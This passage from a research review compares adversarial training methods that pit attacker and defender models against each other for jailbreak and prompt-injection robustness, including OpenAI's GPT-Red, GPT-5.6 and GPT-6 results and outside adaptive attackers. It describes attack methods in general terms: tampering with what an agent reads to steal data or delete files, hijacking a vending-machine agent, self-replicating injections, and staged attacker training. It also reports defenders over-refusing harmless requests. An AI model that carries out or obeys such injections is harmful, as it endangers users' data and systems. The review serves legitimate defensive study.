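Bullwinkel and colleagues also compare AdvGRPO with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, since all three have trained the same 7B defender. They copied the figures for the other two methods from the AdvGame paper, where the untrained model's attack success rate on WildGuardTest is 38.6%, compared with 23.7% in their own paper. Self-RedTeam's 22.0% is a 43% relative reduction from the AdvGame paper's baseline, but it looks like almost no improvement when compared with 23.7%.

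Measuring each system against its own paper's baseline removes some of this distortion. For Self-RedTeam, the table uses the AdvGame paper's measurements.

| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | −47% | −41% | 0% | −43% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | −57% | −63% | −35% | −92% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | −75% | −75% | −39% | −93% |
| AdvGame | −85% | −88% | −72% | −97% |

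AdvGame does better on all four. The correction also removes an apparent advantage of AdvGRPO. AdvGRPO's defenders answered 94% to 96% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 81% for AdvGame's, but the untrained model answered 96% in the AdvGRPO paper and 82% in the AdvGame paper. Neither method changed the figure by more than about 2 points.

These rankings are weak evidence about which way of training the two sides is better, because the systems used very different amounts of compute. A Self-RedTeam run takes 8 to 16 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 768 GPU-hours (48 hours on 16 of the same chips). They also used a judge with 32 billion parameters for the Qwen experiments, while Self-RedTeam's usual judge has 7 billion.

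The choice of judge also affects MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues used the safety classifier Qwen3Guard both to reward the defender and to score most of the benchmarks. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the attack success rate on unmodified HarmBench requests fell from 25.0% to 1.9% after training. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, it fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. MAGIC's fit to Qwen3Guard can't fully explain this discrepancy, because the Self-RedTeam defender shows it too, with 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o. The two tests may also have used different settings.

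### What the training costs in usefulness

A defender can have a low attack success rate and still be nearly useless because it refuses too many harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO allowed 1.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks and 0.3% of DAN's, but answered only 45.6% of disguised harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, an earlier training loop that alternates between freezing the attacker and freezing the defender. Its defender, built on the older Llama 3 8B, allowed 0.1% of WildJailbreak's attacks and answered 11.2% of the harmless requests. Its balanced score is about 56%, barely above that of a model that refuses everything.

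The standard version of AdvGame has a milder form of the same problem. The share of disguised harmless requests that the defender answered fell from 100% to 94.4% on Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% on Llama. Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama-based attacker, which they think was too weak to write many harmless requests that look like attacks. On XSTest, where single words make a request look dangerous, the Llama defender answered slightly more than before. Developers who measure over-refusal with only one of these benchmarks could miss it.

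Defenders lose little general knowledge. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, usually stayed within about a point of the original model's. Their ability to follow instructions is more easily damaged. Self-RedTeam's 14B defender met all the formatting and wording instructions in 74.3% of prompts on the IFEval benchmark, down from 80.4%. The defender that trained on plain requests scored about the same (74.6%), so escalation doesn't explain the drop. The more likely cause is the private reasoning that Self-RedTeam requires before each answer, because self-play without it scored 79.9%. Wen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and required such reasoning only from the attacker.

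Dropping the private reasoning risks making the defender refuse more harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam's defender without private reasoning resisted 97.6% of WildJailbreak's attacks but answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests. With both private reasoning and chat examples, it answered 93.6% of those requests.

Adding chat examples to training reversed most of the loss in conversational quality. Reinforcement learning with private reasoning lowered the 14B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.9% to 21.0% with self-play and to 22.5% with plain requests. With chat examples, the win rates were 38.1% and 35.5%, respectively. MAGIC's defender, trained without such examples, kept its win rate at 7 billion parameters, but at 14 billion its win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

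### Compute and stability

Liu and colleagues found that self-play, which also trains the attacker, took 44% to 48% longer than training on plain requests. Half of the requests pass through the attacker, and each of those adds one more training text, so the training data grows by 50%. The defender gets roughly the same number of examples either way. When both sides also trained on chat examples, the two runs on Llama took almost the same time, 3 hours 33 minutes with self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes without.

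A frozen attacker could save more than this, because a developer can generate its attacks once and reuse them for many defenders. None of the studies used that saving to give the frozen side more attacks or more varied ones. They therefore haven't tested the skeptics' alternative, a large and varied collection of attacks from strong frozen models.

Training both sides together can also be unstable. Paulus and colleagues found the GRPO version of AdvGame unstable, and on Qwen it ended with attack success rates two to three times those of the standard version. When one model plays both roles, the attacker may also refuse to write attacks. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker based on Llama 3.1 8B refused in 25% of about 4,500 samples, apparently because the model's caution as a defender carried over. The Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% of the time. Paulus and colleagues cite this behaviour as a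 reason to train two separate models, although Safety Self-Play's defender was slightly stronger with a shared one.

### Old attacks and adaptive ones

Each of the four defenders ended up resisting the attacker it trained with much better than at the start, which is the easiest test of robustness. For example, AdvGame's attacker could break the original Qwen model within ten tries on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, but it could break the trained defender on only 11.3%.

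The defenders also improve on the benchmarks' held-out attacks, which are fixed and fairly old. Self-RedTeam uses a version of HarmBench whose jailbreaks come from 15 attack methods run against 22 earlier models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. None of these jailbreaks were tuned to the defenders being tested. A better score shows that the training generalises beyond its own attacker, but a determined attacker would also try attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

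Three of the four papers also ran attacks that adapt to the finished defender. Besides PAIR, these include GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for effective attack text, and X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5 7B before and after training, as measured in each system's own paper.

| System | WildJailbreak (fixed attacks) | PAIR | Most successful adaptive attack |
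|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | X-Teaming, 88% → 80% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 44.4% → 25.3% | X-Teaming, 94.9% → 85.4% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 45.0% → 7.2% | GCG, 61.6% → 25.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC clearly fail this test. X-Teaming, which made up to ten attempts per request, broke at least 80% of the cases. AdvGame did much better, though its results don't include X-Teaming. It was weakest against GCG, whose attacks are often unreadable strings, while its own attacker writes ordinary language. The attacks used in these tests are also standard methods, mostly with default settings, so they fall short of the attackers Nasr and colleagues recommend.

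Results also depend on who runs the test. PAIR's success rate against the 7B Self-RedTeam defender was 18.5% in Liu and colleagues' own test, 31.9% in Wen and colleagues' and 37.2% in Paulus and colleagues'. The improvement over each paper's untrained baseline still differs, at 39%, 28% and 17% respectively.

All three papers used adaptive attacks to compare the co-trained defender with the original model, and two also included rival defences. The most important gap is that none ran adaptive attacks on the defender trained on plain requests or against a frozen attacker, so co-training's advantage over those alternatives was measured only with fixed attacks.

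## OpenAI's GPT-Red and the models trained with it

The four systems in that comparison trained small open models, some of them in a few hours. OpenAI has used the method on its commercial models. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and they call this the largest documented safety training run. They then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

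According to the July 2026 paper, OpenAI has used attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red puts the start at GPT-5.3. Either way, several of the models that OpenAI compares with GPT-5.6 had already received some of this training.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red plays an outsider who can tamper with one thing an agent reads, such as a search result or a downloaded file. It usually gets the user's latest message and that item's original content, which is more than most real attackers would know. But it can't change anything privileged, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

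OpenAI builds most of the attack scenarios from tasks it already uses to train its models' general abilities. It interrupts the agent partway through a task and lets the attacker edit what the agent is about to read. The supply of scenarios therefore grows with the range of tasks. The scenarios cover web browsing, email and calendars, calls to outside software, and coding. In some, the attack has to be an image, such as a doctored document.

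One round of training has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task and a defender from a varied population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it as often as its budget allows, and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks look for violations of the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
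5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 3 is the biggest departure from most published loops, in which the attacker writes an attack without seeing how the defender reacts to a draft. GPT-Red also has a terminal, so it can write a program that tests many variations at once. Like the harmless requests in the chatbot loops, the reward in step 6 discourages the defender from being too cautious, because an agent that stops working when it sees something suspicious hasn't finished its task.

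### What the controlled experiments found

Before the full run, Wallace and colleagues studied the algorithm on a smaller scale, using only direct prompt injections. The attacker started as an internal model without the usual training to refuse, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model prompted to attack, a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained alongside its attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests, as optimists about escalation would expect.

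Like the academic studies, the experiment lacks a comparison with an attacker that was trained and then frozen, because neither of its frozen attackers had been trained to attack. The gain may therefore come from having a well-trained attacker, whether or not it keeps training during the run. The tests also favoured the co-trained defender. Five of OpenAI's six test sets of direct injections came from its own attackers, most of them trained, so the co-trained defender had probably practised on attacks more like those in the tests. Wallace and colleagues report no repeat runs.

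They also matched attackers from different stages of one run with defenders from different stages, much as Tseng and colleagues did for Go. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so there was no sign that the attacker was cycling. Attackers that trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. Tava's study found a similar difference in the first half of training, but most of it had disappeared by the end.

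Even a co-trained attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks when it faced only one defender. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders, preferably ones robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would beat them all. The evidence that this works is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse by reading them, and they don't report a measure such as ADR. Their experiment with nine frozen defenders shows that the attacker adapts to its target, but an attacker could do that by learning one narrow trick for each defender.

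The finished GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI reports that in a copy of a public prompt-injection challenge from 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that advantage comes from testing attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which was not trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the defender beforehand. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the hard ones.

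GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the live agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering an item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. In Nasr and colleagues' tests the year before, human red-teamers had beaten the automated search. Wallace and colleagues don't think GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may come up with kinds of attack that it misses.

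### How well GPT-5.6 resists

The results for GPT-5.6 vary enormously with the test:

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, withheld datasets, coding agents | GPT-Red | Over 50%, up to 89% |
| Public challenge, new attacks | GPT-Red, querying GPT-5.6 | Over 96% |
| Hardest direct-injection scenarios | GPT-Red, querying GPT-5.6 | 99.95% |
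| Public challenge, original attacks | People, attacking other models | 100% |
| Attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning | An earlier OpenAI attacker | 95.9% |

GPT-5.6 did worst in the top row, where it failed against between a tenth and a half of the attacks in these held-out sets, even though it had trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks. Some of those failures may be scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the original challenge, so that set can't measure any further progress. The grader marked one human attack there as a success, but a person who checked it found that GPT-5.6 had resisted it.

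The public challenge's results of 84% and below 4% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. The later figure is its average success rate over all attempts, including early drafts that were never likely to work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives this average as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the three versions of the model.

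A persistent attacker would succeed in far more than 3.77% of cases. If attempts were independent, ten per case would succeed in 32% of cases and a hundred would succeed in 98%. The real figures are probably lower, because cases differ in difficulty. The Decoder still expects a good number of attacks to succeed over hundreds of attempts, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5. However, OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

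A model could easily get such scores by refusing legitimate work. OpenAI reports that it tested for over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, but it publishes no figures for either.

### How much of the gain comes from GPT-Red?

The largest improvement is on attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type of attack, and the test attacks came from a training run that specialised in it. GPT-Red also uses this type of attack, so GPT-5.6 had almost certainly trained on similar ones. The result is useful because it shows that OpenAI can largely fix a weakness once its attacker has found it, but it does not show that GPT-5.6 can resist a type of attack that no OpenAI attacker has found.

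Most of the other tests have a similar weakness. Five of the six direct benchmarks come from OpenAI's attackers, and the sixth is Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game. GPT-Red also wrote the new attacks on the public challenge. It could adapt them to GPT-5.6 by trial and error, which made the test harder than a fixed list of attacks. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's output, and GPT-Red's weights had never been trained against GPT-5.6. The test was therefore weaker than one using a new adaptive attacker. Researchers outside OpenAI have since trained such an attacker, and it breaks versions of GPT-5.6.

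One of OpenAI's benchmarks partly measures flaws in the scoring. Its short, odd requests exploit ambiguities in the rules or in the program that checks them. For example, a reasonable reply in another language can set off a check for banned symbols. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use such tricks. So even rule-based checks, which seem to avoid the weaknesses of using a model as the judge, can reward an attacker for failures that aren't real, and a defender trained on those failures learns to satisfy the checking program.

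A more basic problem with the comparison to GPT-5.1 is that GPT-5.6 is a later, more capable model that differs in much more than its training on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without those attacks. OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier is a closer comparison, and it failed six times as often as GPT-5.6 on the hardest direct benchmark. But that model had probably trained with a precursor of GPT-Red, and it also differs from GPT-5.6 in other ways.

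Some indirect evidence comes from jailbreaks, which were a smaller part of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often several models refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-Red and other attackers had written these prompts to break earlier GPT models:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
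| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Overall, GPT-5.6 hardly beat GPT-5.5 here, although OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injection rose with each release. This suggests that the gains on prompt injection came from training aimed at it, rather than from a general improvement in robustness, and that they didn't carry over to jailbreaks. The evidence is only suggestive, because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat models of that period, and they may have targeted one of the two models more than the other.

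GPT-Red's weights were frozen during GPT-5.6's training, so that training was not strictly an escalation loop. Sceptics would recommend this approach, which trains the defender on a large collection of attacks from a strong frozen attacker. Co-training may still be the best way to produce such an attacker, but GPT-5.6's results can't settle whether the defender also has to be part of the loop.

### The GPT-6 models

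OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and describes its training as a scaled-up version of the GPT-Red approach. OpenAI reports that, on the same automated tests, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, and resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later that month. Their latest figures in the table come from OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, and 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, also cover the update.

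| Model | Direct injections resisted | Indirect injections resisted | Indirect ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 97.06% | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% | 4.20% |

Astra's indirect failure rate is about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but GPT-6 Sol's is only a quarter lower, and GPT-6 Luna does worse than the model it replaced. In September, OpenAI described both of these cheaper models as substantially more robust than their predecessors. The October versions may be weaker, or OpenAI may have changed the test or remeasured the older models. If the figures are comparable, a new generation isn't necessarily more robust at every price. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 and published its system card on November 17.

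All of these models score close to the ceiling on direct injections, so their scores on indirect injections are now more useful for comparing them. Indirect injections also matter more for agents, which constantly read material that strangers have written.

Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition with 272,000 attempts, provides a check from outside the company. It ran 1,810 selected attacks from its early-2026 competitions against Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table sets its results beside what GPT-Red's single-attempt rates would imply over 15 independent attempts:

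| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, one attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-Red, 15 attempts if independent | 44% | 3% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra is clearly better on both tests, but the improvement is about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks and about fourteenfold by the calculation from GPT-Red's attacks. Astra's 8.5% is also well above the 3% that the calculation predicts, even though variation in difficulty normally makes the real figure lower than predicted. Gray Swan's attacks may be harder because it selected them from a much larger number. But these results would also be expected if part of Astra's robustness were specific to GPT-Red and its relatives.

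The 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol is higher than the 20.0% in the Gray Swan figures that Schneier quoted, so the two rounds of testing probably used different attacks or settings. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may explain some of the drop.

Astra's jailbreak results are better evidence of generalisation. For each category, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of training. It reports only the combined score, but we can use that to calculate a minimum refusal rate for the held-out half. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, so even if every failure was in the held-out half, it refused 83% of that half. The same calculation gives at least 89% in the other four categories. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cybersecurity prompts and fewer in every other category, so most of Astra's improvement must extend beyond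 the attackers it trained with. However, the prompts are fixed, and nobody tuned them to Astra.

OpenAI also tested models against held-out attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, which it describes as quite different from the attackers used in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these too. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's jailbreak scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones. It reports that Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6.

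OpenAI's own red-teamers still found new jailbreaks through automated searches. These jailbreaks got help with developing software exploits even with Astra's safeguards in place, and OpenAI then added countermeasures. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (in equivalents of Nvidia's older A100 chip) just to run the model under test. The red-teamers could see internal information that an outsider wouldn't have. Four private firms with less access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

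### Self-replicating injections

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a class of prompt injection that spreads like a computer worm. An agent reads the injected text and copies it into its own emails or files, where other agents may read it and do the same. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found these injections in June, during GPT-5.6's adversarial training, and knows of no real incident involving them.

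In the experiments OpenAI described, it gave the attacker the usual goals and also had it try to make the defender repeat the injection where others could read it. A training loop can search for new ways to reach its goals, but it does not reward the attacker for finding kinds of harm outside them, so the variety of attacks depends partly on the developers' imagination. These injections worked on agents running GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since added self-replication to the attacker's goals for training future models and expects those models to resist it better.

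Self-replicating injections can also spread at success rates that would otherwise seem low. Suppose each infected agent's messages reach m other agents, and a share p of those agents copy the injection in turn. The number of infected agents grows if mp is greater than 1. At GPT-6 Sol's average rate for indirect injections, 2.87%, each infected agent would have to reach about 35 others, and at Astra's 0.21%, about 480. Those rates are for injections in general, and self-replicating ones may be harder or easier to resist. But an agent that emails a large company's staff could easily reach 35 other agents.

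## Do the trained defenders withstand attackers from outside the loop?

The strictest test of a defender is a new attacker that adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences this way in October 2025. Three of them had trained a model on attacks: Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which defend against prompt injections. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and an automated search succeeded almost as often against Meta SecAlign.

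These attackers had more help than most outsiders would. The reinforcement-learning attacker started from a model without safety training, read the methods section of each defence's paper, and had 32 sessions of five attempts on every case. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. Nasr and colleagues consider this fair because it follows the usual practice in computer security.

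The three failures are evidence against training on attacks collected in advance, which is not what supporters of escalation propose. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust when it searched for new attacks inside the training loop, though only to the kind of attack it searched for. Of the 12 defenses, Data Sentinel comes closest to using such a loop. It detects prompt injections, and its developers trained it with a minimax objective, as Mądry and colleagues did for images. The reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it in every case, but one detector isn't much evidence about loops in general.

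Nasr and colleagues ask developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences, and to claim only that these attempts failed. They want developers to also use human attackers who are told how the defence works. They warn against tuning a defence to beat the attacks Nasr and colleagues used, since it would be no more convincing than one tuned to an older benchmark.

### A small attacker against GPT-5.6

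In September 2026, Yin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's newer models. Their attacker was Qwen3-4B, an open model with only four billion parameters. It could query its targets through their public interfaces but couldn't see their weights or output probabilities. The researchers used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases in which an agent works on GitHub (a site for sharing code), shops online or handles everyday tasks. They trained the attacker on the GitHub cases, then tested it on all 560, with ten attacks per case.

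| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

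The rows differ only in the sequence of targets. The starting model, the training algorithm (PISmith) and the training cases were the same in each. An attacker that had trained on GPT-5-nano alone failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts on the training cases, so it had no successes to learn from. After a stage against Luna, it succeeded against Terra 1.9% of the time. That rate is poor for an attack, but it gave the last stage enough informative groups to train on.

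The overall figures include the GitHub cases the attacker trained on. On the other 380 cases, ASR@10 works out at about 93% for Luna and 39% for Terra, so some of what the attacker learned carried over to new tasks. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark of simulated agent tasks, Yin and colleagues' attackers also reached an ASR@10 of 72.5% against Luna and 29.9% against Terra without having trained on it.

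The zeros in the table could mislead anyone who evaluates defenders. A developer who trained an attacker directly against Luna, using one of the best published methods, could have reported that a fresh adaptive attacker never succeeded. But the same method broke 93.8% of the cases when the attacker had first practised on the right models. A failed attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports whether the attacker ever succeeded during training.

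### Had Luna and Terra trained on GPT-Red's attacks?

The result bears on escalation only if these models went through OpenAI's version of it, which they probably did. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the name GPT-5.6 for Sol, Terra and Luna. The card also reports similar gains for all three. On a set of strong injections in search results and tool outputs, Sol resisted 91.0%, Terra 94.6% and Luna 89.7%, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. However, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red gives figures only for Sol, so the two cheaper models may have had less of this training.

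OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red, had rarely exposed such weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues report that its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, while 69.6% of single attempts by Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against Luna. Sceptics would expect this of a defender that has adapted to one family of attackers. The comparison is loose, because the tests used different tasks and the outside attacker had trained on Luna itself.

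Reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap. Yin and colleagues ran the models at medium effort, while OpenAI tested them at roughly high effort. But when Yin and colleagues varied the effort for Terra, ASR@10 fell only from 48.4% at low effort to 43.6% at high.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. It had access to the user's request, which a stranger planting text on a web page usually wouldn't have. The agents also ran in test environments, and Yin and colleagues describe no safeguards around the model, such as a filter for incoming text or a person who approves payments. The figures are for the models alone, and a well-designed product should do better.

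### One attacker, many targets

Yin and colleagues then tried the attacker from the last stage, without further training, on seven models it had never trained against:

| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
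| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

Before training, the same attacker had an ASR@10 of 0% on five of the first six models and 0.2% on Muse Spark. SecOPD is a defence trained specifically to resist adaptive prompt injections.

GPT-6 Luna is the most informative case because it belongs to the next generation of OpenAI's models. An attacker trained specifically against it could probably score well above 47.3%. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker for one more stage, this time against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, ASR@10 on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The improved attacker also reached 73.9% on Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version that it had never trained against and that Meta describes as more resistant to prompt injections.

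Sceptics can take these results as confirmation that escalating training does not make defenders robust. OpenAI ran what it called the largest documented safety training run, and within about two months a four-billion-parameter model was hijacking two of the resulting defenders. The attacks also worked on models from different companies, so the attacker had found more than a quirk of one model.

Some evidence also supports the optimistic view. Training an attacker directly against its target used to be enough, and the same algorithm had a single-attempt success rate of 95% against GPT-5-nano on another benchmark. Against Terra, the attacker needed two intermediate targets, and a poor choice of one made the attempt fail. Even then, Terra withstood all ten attacks in more than half of the AgentDyn cases. If the attacks had been independent and every case equally hard, an ASR@1 of 18.3% would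 have produced an ASR@10 of 87%, but the actual figure was below 50%, so Terra seems to be robust on many cases and weak on others.

It isn't clear how much GPT-Red contributed to this. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GLM-5.3-flash, which come from other companies, held up better than GPT-6 Luna against the transferred attacks, perhaps partly because the attacker had been trained only against OpenAI's models. Still, ordinary progress in AI models or other safety training can evidently also make a model hard for an untrained attacker to break.

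Yin and colleagues never trained their attacker against Sol, because they couldn't afford the queries. This weakens what looks like the optimists' best example, Sol's attack success rate of 7.3% after ten attempts. On the GitHub cases, their attacker succeeded against Sol 7.9% of the time, about four times its rate against Terra just before the stage that broke Terra, so an attacker with a larger budget would have a promising starting point.

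### CoDeL, a defender that did better

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month, reports a more encouraging result for a defence against indirect prompt injection that keeps looking for new attacks as the defender trains. The researchers first showed a weakness in earlier defences by rewriting 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand so that each took effect several steps later but kept the same goal and placement. Meta SecAlign allowed 6.2% of the original attacks and 20.8% of the rewritten ones. TSGuard, a separate model that checks an agent's actions, allowed 8.3% of the originals and 54.2% of the rewritten ones.

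CoDeL's attacker is a search program that uses a general-purpose language model, GLM-5.2, to write attacks. It keeps a tree of what it has tried on each task and prioritizes branches where attacks succeed often and take effect late, with a bonus for branches it has rarely explored. The attacks shift during training because branches the defender has learned to block lose priority, but only the defender's weights change, so this is not co-training in the strict sense. The defender earns separate rewards for refusing the injection and for making progress on the user's task, and a quarter of its training prompts contain no attack.

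After ten rounds with Qwen2.5 7B as the defender, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had fallen from 36.4% to 4.2%. The defender also completed more tasks when there was no attack, 77.9% compared with 63.2% before training. Yang and colleagues trained another version on AgentDojo's fixed attacks alone. That version blocked every attack by the end of training, but 9.7% of attacks still succeeded in the final test. Searching for new attacks therefore helped, at least compared with training on a small set of handwritten ones. As in the studies of jailbreaks, a strong frozen attacker would have been a tougher comparison.

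Yang and colleagues then tested the finished defender, without retraining it, on two benchmarks whose attacks adapt to the defence. The table compares it with Meta SecAlign and with PIGuard, a filter designed to detect injected text. The fixed-attack figures are for Qwen2.5 7B, and PIGuard's AutoDojo figure is calculated from the reported relative difference.

| Test | CoDeL | Meta SecAlign | PIGuard |
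|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 4.2% | 6.8% | 17.0% |
| AutoDojo, adaptive | 8.1% | 18.9% | 42% |
| ASPI, adaptive | 12.4% | 17.5% | 29.9% |

CoDeL has the lowest failure rate in every row, and its rate rises less on AutoDojo than its rivals' rates do. But that rate still doubles on AutoDojo and triples on ASPI. The comparison leaves out the version trained on fixed attacks, so it can't show how much of CoDeL's advantage under adaptive attack comes from the loop.

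Yang and colleagues ran a third test on 132 delayed attacks, and CoDeL again performed best. CoDeL's own search program had collected these attacks while attacking a frozen defender. The defender hadn't trained on them, but it had trained for ten rounds against the attacker that generated them.

### How strong were those attackers?

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *AutoDojo* to be a modest opponent. They wanted an adaptive test that other researchers could afford to run, and they describe it as one of the cheapest methods of its kind. Instead of training an attacker, they use a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review which earlier injections worked, guess the type of defence and write a new injection. The model gets six rounds per target, is not told which defence is in place, and has to write a single injection that works for several different user requests.

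AutoDojo is still a much better test than a fixed list of attacks. PIGuard, protecting an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, blocked every attack in AgentDojo's standard set but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. AutoDojo also outperformed four other adaptive attacks against most defences when all had the same small budget. However, two of those four train an attacker with reinforcement learning, and six rounds' worth of attempts gives them little chance to learn.

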